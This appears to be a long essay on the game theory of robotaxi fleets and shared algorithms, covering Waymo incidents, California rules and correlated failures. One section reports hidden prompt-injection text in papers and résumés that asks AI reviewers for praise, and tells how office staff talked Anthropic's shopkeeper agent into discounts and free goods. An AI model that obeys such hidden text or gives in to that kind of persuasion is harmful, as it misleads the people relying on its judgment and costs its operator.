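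Frequent reporting could also harm the company. Residents who already dislike the cameras would have reason to think any Waymo could report them to the police, which might lead to more of the vandalism that has little to do with how the cars drive.

### California's rules for citing driverless cars

The law also limits how assertive a fleet can become. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

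Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to an autonomous vehicle company. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves it in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company must forward it to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the incident as dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

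The notice itself carries no fine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, notes that the rules specify no penalty and that it is unclear what the department will do when it receives a notice. Police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department relies largely on the company to report its own violations. But the department can request video and the car's record of speed, braking and steering, which is much better evidence than an officer usually has about a human driver.

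The California DMV's stronger power is to restrict the fleet. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in 2023, officials instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. Under the rules in the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can limit the fleet's size, location and speed, and the conditions in which the cars may drive. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports one such limit, which banned Waymo's cars from freeways but still let them run on city streets.

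A restriction is more likely than a small fine to change a policy. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July. The fleet was growing, so the rise doesn't mean each car parked worse. But 577 of the tickets since January 2025 were for one stretch of street near Pier 39. The fines averaged about 115 dollars and evidently didn't lead the company to fix its parking there quickly. Waymo says it pays the fines through a city programme for fleets and is working on the problem.

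The rules push operators to make their cars yield to pedestrians but also to keep them from getting stuck. A company can receive a notice if its car fails to yield, and it may have to report a car that gets stuck in a traffic lane as an "immobilization", stating how long it stopped and any attempts to move it. These reports cover only cars that a person had to retrieve or drive away, on the spot or remotely, so they don't supply the missing count of how often people block robotaxis. They would leave out a case like the one in San Francisco, where a man punched a car's windows for six minutes, because that car drove off by itself.

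Companies must also report hard braking, including what kind of object the car was braking for. These reports would be useful evidence of people forcing their way in front of the cars, but according to the Assembly's paper, they are required only for cars with a testing permit on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Waymo's commercial cars are therefore exempt, and most crosswalks where people step out are on slower streets.

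### Who leads and who follows

Whether a new policy discourages pushing depends partly on who adapts to whom. In what game theorists call a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a course of action, and the follower observes it and adapts.

In chicken, the side that commits first has the advantage. With V = 2 and C = 10, if a fleet commits to holding its ground and drivers know this, their best response is to wait, so the fleet gets 2 and the drivers get 0. If the drivers commit to pushing and the fleet adapts, the payoffs are reversed. Cooper and colleagues found the same in their bridge game, where, without a cap on the participant's pay, the best policy for the program's car was to cross first every time.

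Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, prove that under certain conditions the party that updates more slowly leads. Its choice stays in place long enough for the faster party to find a best response, so it can choose with that response in mind. In their example of a spam filter, if the filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If the company retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to consider how the filter will react to each new batch.

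People can exploit a system that reacts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together, so that the pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares. They then logged back on and collected the higher fares.

A robotaxi fleet may lead drivers but come closer to following pedestrians. By the earlier estimates, a driver with two encounters a day learns within about two days that a fleet yields, while a pedestrian who learns alone needs about 25. Suppose the company changed how its cars handle contested encounters every two weeks, in response to how people had lately behaved. (Updates to maps or sensors don't count as policy changes here.) Drivers would have adapted fully to each version before the next one arrived, so the fleet would lead. Pedestrians would still be learning when the policy changed, so the fleet would be closer to following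 them.

Leading isn't always an advantage. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a company predicts an outcome from a measured trait, and people can shift the trait by up to two units to raise their score. When the company leads, people shift it by the full two units, the company's average loss is 0.4, and people gain 0.4. When people lead, they shift it by only one unit, because the company would respond to a larger shift by giving the trait less weight. The company's loss falls to 0.25 and people's gain rises to 0.5, so both sides prefer that people lead. In chicken, the two sides can't both gain from a change of leader, because their payoffs add up to V whichever goes first.

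A fleet can lead only if it keeps its commitment when someone tests it. While drivers are still learning that the cars won't yield, some will push, and in the example each clash makes both sides lose 4. No operator can let its cars hit people to enforce a commitment, so a robotaxi can commit to taking its turn promptly but not to refusing to brake. If the cars yielded at random instead of never, there would be fewer clashes, but some would still happen.

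### When repeated retraining settles down

Companies often retrain a model on recent data, which reflects how people responded to the previous version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines when this repeated retraining settles. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to another road.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the company deploys it. Each new version minimises the average loss, or prediction error, on the data from the version before. The model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

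ε < γ/β.

Here the sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as θ or the data change. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss can have, so when γ is large, the loss rises steeply as θ moves away from its best value. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining shrinks the distance toward zero if this factor is below 1.

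Suppose the company running a fleet predicts that a share θ of drivers will push. It records y = 1 for each driver who pushes and y = 0 for each who waits, then retrains to minimise the average of (y − θ)²/2, which sets the new θ to the share who pushed last time. For this loss β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. The cars drive more assertively when θ is higher, which discourages drivers from pushing. In one town the share who push is 0.6 − 0.5θ, so ε is 0.5. In another, where drivers respond more strongly, it is 0.88 − 1.2θ, but never below zero, and ε is 1.2. Both towns have a stable point at 40 per cent, and in both θ starts at 30 per cent.

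| Software version | Expected share who push, ε = 0.5 | Expected share who push, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 52% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 19.3% |
| 6 | 40.3% | 64.9% |
| 7 | 39.8% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 75.8% |
| 9 | 40.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 88% |
| 11 | 40.0% | 0% |

Where ε is 0.5, the forecast's distance from 40 per cent halves with each version. Where ε is 1.2, that distance grows by a fifth with each version until the forecast alternates indefinitely between 0 and 88 per cent. Drivers there would meet timid cars after one update and assertive cars after the next, so what they had just learned would no longer be true.

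The company could stop the swings by moving θ only halfway towards the latest figure. In the example, the forecast would go from 30 to 41 per cent, then to 39.9, and soon settle at 40. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can converge at a higher sensitivity when some people don't respond to the fleet at all. If half the drivers in the second town were visitors who had never heard of the policy, ε would effectively fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the forecasts would converge.

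Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable point. The outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Drivers would behave much like this if they all had the same V and C and knew h exactly, because they would all switch from pushing to waiting once h passed V/C. Real drivers have different thresholds and learn at different speeds, so their response is more gradual and retraining is more likely to reach a stable point.

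The condition doesn't directly apply to a real robotaxi. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails, and the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without convexity, under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond. Nobody outside the companies knows how strongly people's behaviour responds to an update, so there is no estimate of ε for any city.

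A stable policy can still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the best policy, accounting for people's reactions, is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose, and that retraining is guaranteed to end near it only when people respond weakly and the loss is well behaved. In the driver game, a fleet that learns to keep yielding to drivers who always push has a stable policy but earns nothing from them. Holding its ground in front of drivers who always wait is just as stable and earns the fleet 2 each time, but retraining on data from the yielding fleet would never produce that policy.

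## When every copy has the same weakness

When an operator updates its policy, every car in the fleet changes, so any flaw in the policy is in every car. The flaw can cause problems so rarely that the fleet's average record still looks good, yet stop hundreds of cars in the same hour when it does.

### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet a junction where the traffic lights have failed, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging it. If their errors are independent, about ten get it wrong. The total varies little, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 3.1, and it exceeds 20 less than once in 500 events. Now suppose the 1,000 drivers are copies of one policy, which has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about such junctions. The average is still ten, but in 99 events out of 100 none of them gets it wrong, and in the other all 1,000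 do.

Most groups fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two drivers' errors, p the chance of an error and n the number of drivers, the variance of the total is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

When ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 31.6. The share of drivers who err then varies as much as it would among ten independent drivers, so adding more cars barely reduces the variation.

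The worst case matters most when harm grows faster than the number of errors. Ten stuck cars spread over a city are a nuisance, but 1,000 can block the tow trucks sent for them. If harm rises with the square of the number of stuck cars, the independent drivers cause about 110 units of harm on average, and the copies cause 10,000. To do as little harm, the shared policy would have to fail about one-ninetieth as often as a single human driver.

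However, copies fail together only if they meet the same situation together. On an ordinary day, a thousand Waymos are in different places, and a flaw that shows up in 1 per cent of situations affects about ten of them, much as it would with human drivers. A power cut can put them all in the same situation at once, and so can a person who has found the flaw, like the man in Denver with his traffic cones.

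### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. That day, cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

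Waymo's robotaxis had coped well at first. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the trouble built up as the blackout lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some accounts describe this as 1,500 stalled cars, which is probably too high, because one car can stop several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in the whole country.

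The company employed 70 remote operators for those 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is plenty when requests are independent. In the third quarter of 2026, by Hubbard's count, the remote team helped Waymo's Californian cars about 1.2 times a minute on average. But suppose 1,000 cars need help within a few minutes and each request takes an operator two minutes. The 70 operators would clear 35 requests a minute, so the last car would wait nearly half an hour. The two-minute figure is invented, but any plausible figure would produce a long queue.

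The stalled cars then got in the way of emergency responders. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand, and in two cases first responders did it.

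Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. But the cars' policy also contributed. It is sensible for one car at a dark junction to ask for confirmation, and testing a single car would have revealed no problem. The rule caused trouble only when hundreds of cars followed it at the same time. Waymo concedes that it set up these checks early in its deployment and had to refine them to match its present scale.

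The robotaxis also blocked one another, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in the pictures. He pointed out that remote staff might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since changed the policy for all its cars. Jain said the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't have to contact anyone. This should prevent a repeat of the failure, but it would help less in an earthquake, which might knock out mobile networks and damage roads as well as traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in such a disaster. California has also tightened its rules. According to Maxwell, first responders must now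 be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and a company must clear its cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of being ordered to.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway closures of 2026 went differently. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It recalled over 3,800 cars for the fault in June (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*), and its cars began returning to freeways in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The fault then recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

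On 5 November, three Waymos entered the same closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. If each car had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the closure, three given cars would all miss it one time in a million. Copies that see the same cones from the same angle are likely to make the same choice, so three misses are much less surprising. A badly marked closure can mislead several human drivers too, and nobody has published how many Waymos avoided the Burlingame one.

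Eleven incidents in six weeks are few for a fleet of that size, but the response was abrupt. California based its freeway ban on two events in the Bay Area, the Burlingame closure and the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's own pause extended the halt to Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other metropolitan areas with freeway rides. A person who drives into a work zone can lose their licence without affecting other drivers, but when a car in a fleet does the same, a regulator has no reason to think the other cars would have done any better.

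On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed freeway lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces it to a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* argues that both faults involve the social side of driving, where people improvise and no written rule quite applies. Any one car rarely meets such situations, so an operator may not discover how its policy handles them until many cars are on the road.

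### Fifty orders for one dead-end street

People can also create the shared situation on purpose. At dusk one day in July 2025, Riley Walz, an engineer and prankster, gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered Waymos at the same moment and nobody got in. SFist (2025) reports that each person paid a five-dollar no-show fee, or 250 dollars in total, and that Waymo eventually responded by disabling rides within two blocks until the morning.

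When pranksters ordered fifty Waymos to one dead end, the cars kept coming because each followed the same rule, to drive to the customer, and the dispatch system evidently didn't connect the orders in time. Human taxi drivers would soon have noticed the queue, and some would have turned round or called the dispatcher. The pranksters only had to know that a car would come for each of them. They didn't have to know how the cars behave at junctions or step in front of one.

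*A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026) treats the prank as a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers overwhelm a system with requests that each look legitimate. Walz, the prankster, compared it to the end of a big concert and thought Waymo had handled it well. He has a point, since an operator must cope with crowds of genuine customers anyway. But an operator can prepare for a concert because its end time is published, and a malicious group could choose a street next to a hospital.

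### Strategic classification

Shared language models give people a similar opportunity. Many organisations now use one of a few models to read job applications, review documents or deal with customers. A person who learns what a model responds to can use that knowledge wherever the same model makes the decision.

Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, in which people change what a model sees so as to get a better decision. In the version that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2016), an institution publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A person with features x then presents features x′ instead, chosen to maximise

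f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. People just below the threshold change their features, and people far below it don't bother.

Working out an agent's rule is more worthwhile when many agents share it. Suppose an applicant needs ten hours to work out what a screening program rewards, and values the resulting advantage at two hours of their time per application. The effort is wasted if they send only one application to an employer that uses the program, but if they apply to 20 such employers, the same ten hours of work give them an advantage worth 40 hours.

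The institution can respond by raising its threshold, but Milli, Miller and colleagues showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that this puts a burden on qualified people. If the pass mark is 60 and anyone can inflate a score by 10 points, the institution might raise it to 70. A candidate who deserves 65 used to pass honestly but now has to inflate their score too.

### Hidden text, tailored applications and a generous shopkeeper

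In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions asking for a favourable review in 17 research papers by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. Human readers would overlook the text, but a language model would read it. One co-author defended the hidden text as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI system, which many conferences forbid. The instructions asked for praise, though, when an honest trap could have asked for something harmless that would expose the reviewer. In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues found in experiments that hidden text raised the ratings that language models gave to papers.

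The authors couldn't know which model, if any, a reviewer would use. They relied on a weakness that many models share. These models don't reliably separate the document they are judging from instructions addressed to them.

Job applicants do the same. Gorelick (2025) reported in the New York Times that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. The hiring platform Greenhouse put the share at 1 per cent. The companies may be counting different things or serving different applicants, so neither figure should be applied to job seekers in general.

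Most adaptation by applicants is probably less blatant. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with over 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI system would assess them emphasised their analytical side and downplayed intuition and emotion, because they believed this would be rewarded. Having a language model write the application may work better. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Applicants can benefit without knowing anything about the screener by picking a popular model.

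*Project Vend* (2025) describes a third case, which involved bargaining. In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Staff persuaded the agent over office chat to give them discount codes, and some then used other people's discounts to bargain down their own prices. The agent also gave a few items away. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

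Anthropic later gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent that also ran on Claude. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor is a poor check on a subordinate when both have the same weakness. When the Wall Street Journal installed a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters soon persuaded it to charge nothing.

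All these customers knew they were in an experiment, and many were trying to break the agent for fun. Ordinary shoppers might try less hard. But the customers didn't need any technical skill, and once one found an approach that worked, the rest could copy it, as viewers can copy Rojas's rule for Waymos.

### How a better algorithm can make every firm worse off

A shared algorithm can also do harm when nobody tries to exploit its weaknesses. Replacing many different decision-makers with copies of one, which is called homogenisation, makes their errors coincide. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. They prove, under several standard models of ranking errors, that both firms may adopt a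 more accurate algorithm and end up with worse hires.

An invented example shows how. Candidate A is worth 10 to either firm, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. An evaluator usually ranks them correctly but sometimes puts A last. Human evaluators make this mistake 20 per cent of the time, independently at each firm. The algorithm makes it 10 per cent of the time, but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The table gives the average value of your firm's hire.

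| | The other firm uses people | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Your firm uses people** | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| **Your firm uses the algorithm** | 5.85 | 5.00 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and average 5.00 instead of 5.30. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, although neither firm is taking advantage of anyone. When both firms use people, the second often hires the talent that the first missed, and A goes unhired only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). When both use the algorithm, they miss A together, so A goes unhired 10 per cent of the time.

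The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in the example means overlooking A less than 4 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore shows that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better hiring, but it doesn't show whether any real screening program makes hiring worse.

### Rejected by every employer

Because of the algorithm's error, A gets no job at either firm. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of qualified applicants independently, all ten reject about one qualified applicant in ten million. If they share a screener with the same error rate, all ten reject one in five. The average employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would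 not show the difference.

Their measure compares how often everyone fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance:

homogenisation = observed rate of failure by all ÷ product of the individual failure rates.

If two employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants, we would expect 4 per cent to be wrongly rejected by both through chance alone. If 10 per cent are rejected by both, the measure is the ratio of the two rates, 2.5. Bommasani and colleagues found on standard fairness data sets that models trained on the same data reliably had more homogeneous outcomes. When they adapted one large pretrained model to different tasks, the results were mixed and depended on how they adapted it.

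Measurements from 2025 suggest that competition between AI companies provides less independence than the number of brands implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

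Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accurate models agreeing more often simply because both are right. They also found that a model judging other models favours those similar to itself. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported that different companies' models gave very similar replies even to open-ended requests with no correct answer.

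Models can choose the same wrong answer for reasons other than being similar to each other. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some answer keys contain mistakes, which would mark good models wrong on the same questions. People also share misconceptions, so an employer needs a comparison with the human recruiters the model would replace, which these studies don't provide. Still, the models' errors are correlated, so five models from five companies don't amount to five independent opinions.

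### One fix for every copy

One advantage of a shared policy over a crowd of different drivers is that the operator can correct every car at once. Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. After one car makes a mistake in one city, the operator can improve thousands of others that have never encountered the situation.

But an operator can also distribute a fix that doesn't work. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025 so that they would stay stopped for school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations came later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and in November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix was adequate. The freeway fault also came back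 after a recall. How well a fix to every copy works depends on how well the operator understands what went wrong, and each fix may introduce new faults. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports Walker Smith's view that robotaxis are replacing one set of transport problems with another.

An operator can keep every car out of a situation the cars handle badly until engineers have a fix. Waymo did this by leaving the freeways and, after several cars drove into floodwater, by restricting service in severe weather. No one could do the same with human drivers. Passengers lose some of the service, but the restriction limits how much harm the weakness can do.

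Sharing an algorithm can also help the people it judges. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a large market in which employers either share an algorithm or evaluate applicants independently. Sharing led employers to choose weaker applicants on the whole, as Kleinberg and Raghavan would expect. But more applicants got their first choice, and those who could send many applications had less of an advantage, because a shared algorithm evaluates an applicant the same way every time, while independent evaluators may differ.

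Consistency also helps some people who aren't trying to exploit the cars. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. That training would be of little use if each car behaved differently.

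## Whether a more varied fleet is harder to exploit

First responders benefit when every Waymo behaves alike, but so does a driver who wants to push in front of one. An operator could deliberately make its fleet less uniform by having each car act partly at random, so that the same car sometimes yields and sometimes doesn't, or by running different policies in cars that look identical. Variety also arises unplanned where several companies compete in one city, because their cars look different and drive differently.

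### One refusal in five

In the driver game, with V = 2 and C = 10, all human drivers come to push against a marked fleet that always waits. Pushing instead of waiting gains a driver 1 if the car waits and loses 4 if it doesn't, so the fleet can remove the gain by holding its ground in 20 per cent of contested encounters, which is the threshold V/C. The fleet therefore needs to hold its ground only as often as human drivers in the model push against one another, which is also 20 per cent of the time.

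A fleet could have every car hold its ground at random one time in five, or have one car in five always hold its ground while the rest always wait. A stranger who meets one car once can't tell these fleets apart, because h is 20 per cent either way. But if one car in five is always firm, a driver who has seen a car yield knows that it will yield next time, which isn't true if each car chooses afresh. People could also publish the number plates of the firm cars, since Austin has over 300 Waymos and only about 60 would be firm.

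An operator would have to set the refusal rate well above 20 per cent. By the rule of succession, a newcomer who has seen four yields in a row estimates the risk of a refusal at below 20 per cent and starts to push. This happens to 41 per cent of newcomers (0.8⁴) if the true rate is 20 per cent, and to 13 per cent if it is 40 per cent. A driver in a hurry, with a V of 3, will also keep pushing until the rate reaches 30 per cent.

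### When people can tell the firm cars apart

If the firm cars look different, people give way to them and push against the rest. Michieli and Badia assume that people can recognise automated cars by their unusual appearance, so the cyclist in their game draws this kind of distinction. The table shows average payoffs per encounter between a fleet car and a human driver, once drivers have learned what the fleet does. "A fifth" means slightly more than 20 per cent, so that waiting is clearly better where drivers can't tell the cars apart.

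| Marked fleet | Drivers' best response | Fleet's payoff | Driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every car always waits | Push | 0 | 2 |
| Every car holds its ground a fifth of the time | Wait | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A fifth of the cars always hold their ground, and all look alike | Wait | 1.2 (firm cars 2, others 1) | 0.8 |
| A fifth of the cars always hold their ground, and look different | Wait for the firm cars, push against the others | 0.4 (firm cars 2, others 0) | 1.6 |

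Firm cars protect yielding ones only when people can't tell them apart. If brands are visibly different, only the firm ones benefit, so competition doesn't protect a cautious brand. Having more brands only slows people's learning, which takes about four months for the pedestrian in the earlier example. After that, the cautious company's passengers get the slowest rides in town, which gives the company a commercial reason to make its cars firmer too.

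People can work out a car's policy even if it has no logo. If an operator made its cars hold their ground only when they carried a passenger, drivers could look through the window and push in front of the empty ones. So whether a car holds its ground mustn't depend on anything people outside can see.

### Inspections that nobody can predict

Police have long faced a similar problem. Suppose an airport has five approach roads and enough officers for one checkpoint. A smuggler gains 1 by getting through and loses 4 if caught, the same stakes as in the driver game. If the police move the checkpoint from road to road in a fixed order, the smuggler takes an open road every time. If they choose a road at random each day, the smuggler has a 20 per cent chance of meeting the checkpoint on any road and gains nothing on average. The police can even publish the odds, as long as they keep each day's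 choice secret.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomize their road checkpoints since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which the police act as leader by committing to a set of odds. In the paper's simple example, the leader gets a payoff of 2 if both sides choose at the same time, but 3.5 if it commits to a coin toss between its two options.

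ARMOR chooses some options more often than others. If the police have two checkpoints for three sites, and sites A and B matter much more than C, it might choose A and B together 70 per cent of the time and each of the other pairs 15 per cent. A fleet could likewise refuse to yield more often where losing its turn would delay the most people. Randomising would also be easier for a fleet than for people. Before ARMOR, the airport police alternated their checkpoints, which made them predictable.

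By the payoffs in the researchers' own model, three dog teams with weighted odds protected the airport better than six with equal odds. The evidence from the airport is weaker. The police praised the program and made several arrests at its checkpoints, but Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) notes that it is hard to prove a program prevented an attack.

Two field experiments with comparison groups give better evidence. In Rajasthan, India, researchers assigned 123 of 183 police stations to run drink-driving checkpoints. Some stations always used the location that the local police chief thought best, on the same day each week, and others chose at random each night among the chief's three best locations. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* reports that the randomly placed checkpoints cut night accidents by 29 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent. *The Efficient Deployment of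 Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) gives reductions of 17 and 25 per cent for these checkpoints, but J-PAL gives those figures for both kinds of checkpoint together. Both sources report that fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Drivers had learned where the checkpoints were and taken other roads.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied market vendors in Chile who sold hake during the September fishing ban. Government inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, while researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy the fish. Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 points for predictable visits, which was not distinguishable from zero.

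In Rajasthan, surprise checkpoints worked better when police held them more often. In Chile, however, two visits a week seemed to work less well than one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think vendors learned from frequent visits how to avoid a fine, for example by hiding the fish or by freezing it and claiming they had bought it before the ban. Drivers might similarly learn from a fleet's frequent refusals how to get past a firm car, perhaps by moving far enough into the junction that it has to stop.

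### Delay, danger and the law

A robotaxi must still brake if the other driver keeps coming, so its refusal to yield can only delay that driver. Suppose V is ten seconds. If losing a standoff delays a driver by 50 seconds, the car needs to hold its ground in 20 per cent of encounters to deter pushing. If the delay is 15 seconds, the rate rises to 67 per cent, and if it is ten or less, no rate is high enough. Standoffs also delay the car's own passenger and everyone behind, though less often than if the car always held its ground. If one driver in ten still pushed, a car that always held its ground would have a standoff in 10 per cent of contested encounters, and a car that did so a quarter of the time would have one in 2.5 per cent.

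Refusing to let a driver cut in may still help the traffic behind. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models drivers who know that automated cars will brake for them. These drivers accept a 12-metre gap in front of an automated car but want 23 metres in front of a human driver. Each cut-in makes the automated car brake, which slows the traffic behind it. When half the vehicles are automated, the road's capacity falls from about 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300. The loss is greatest when about 45 per cent of vehicles are automated, the share at which aggressive drivers and yielding cars meet most often. Capacity recovers fully only above 85 per cent.

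These figures depend on how long each cut-in disturbs traffic. Song assumes 20 seconds, and the loss ranges from about 1 per cent at five seconds to 9 per cent at 25. Song also assumes that human drivers believe other people will never let them in, which maximises the contrast with automated cars. Song suggests that automated cars sometimes refuse a cut-in or close the gap to under 12 metres, but doesn't simulate either. A 12-metre gap gives a car 1.2 seconds to react at 36 km/h but less than half a second at 90 km/h, so closing the gap would be dangerous on a fast road.

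In a contested encounter, Soni and Fox's slow-moving car chose at random between full and half speed every half-second, with odds that came from the game of chicken. Soni and Fox had to remove pedestrians from the data that the car's obstacle avoidance used, because otherwise it would have stopped for them every time. They relied instead on the safety passenger, which was acceptable at such a low speed but would not be on a street. A real fleet would have to keep its emergency braking and randomise only earlier choices, such as how promptly a car sets off.

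Random behaviour is also harder to test. To measure a 20 per cent refusal rate to within two percentage points, engineers need about 1,540 trials of each kind of encounter. They would need far more to check that rare combinations of choices are safe.

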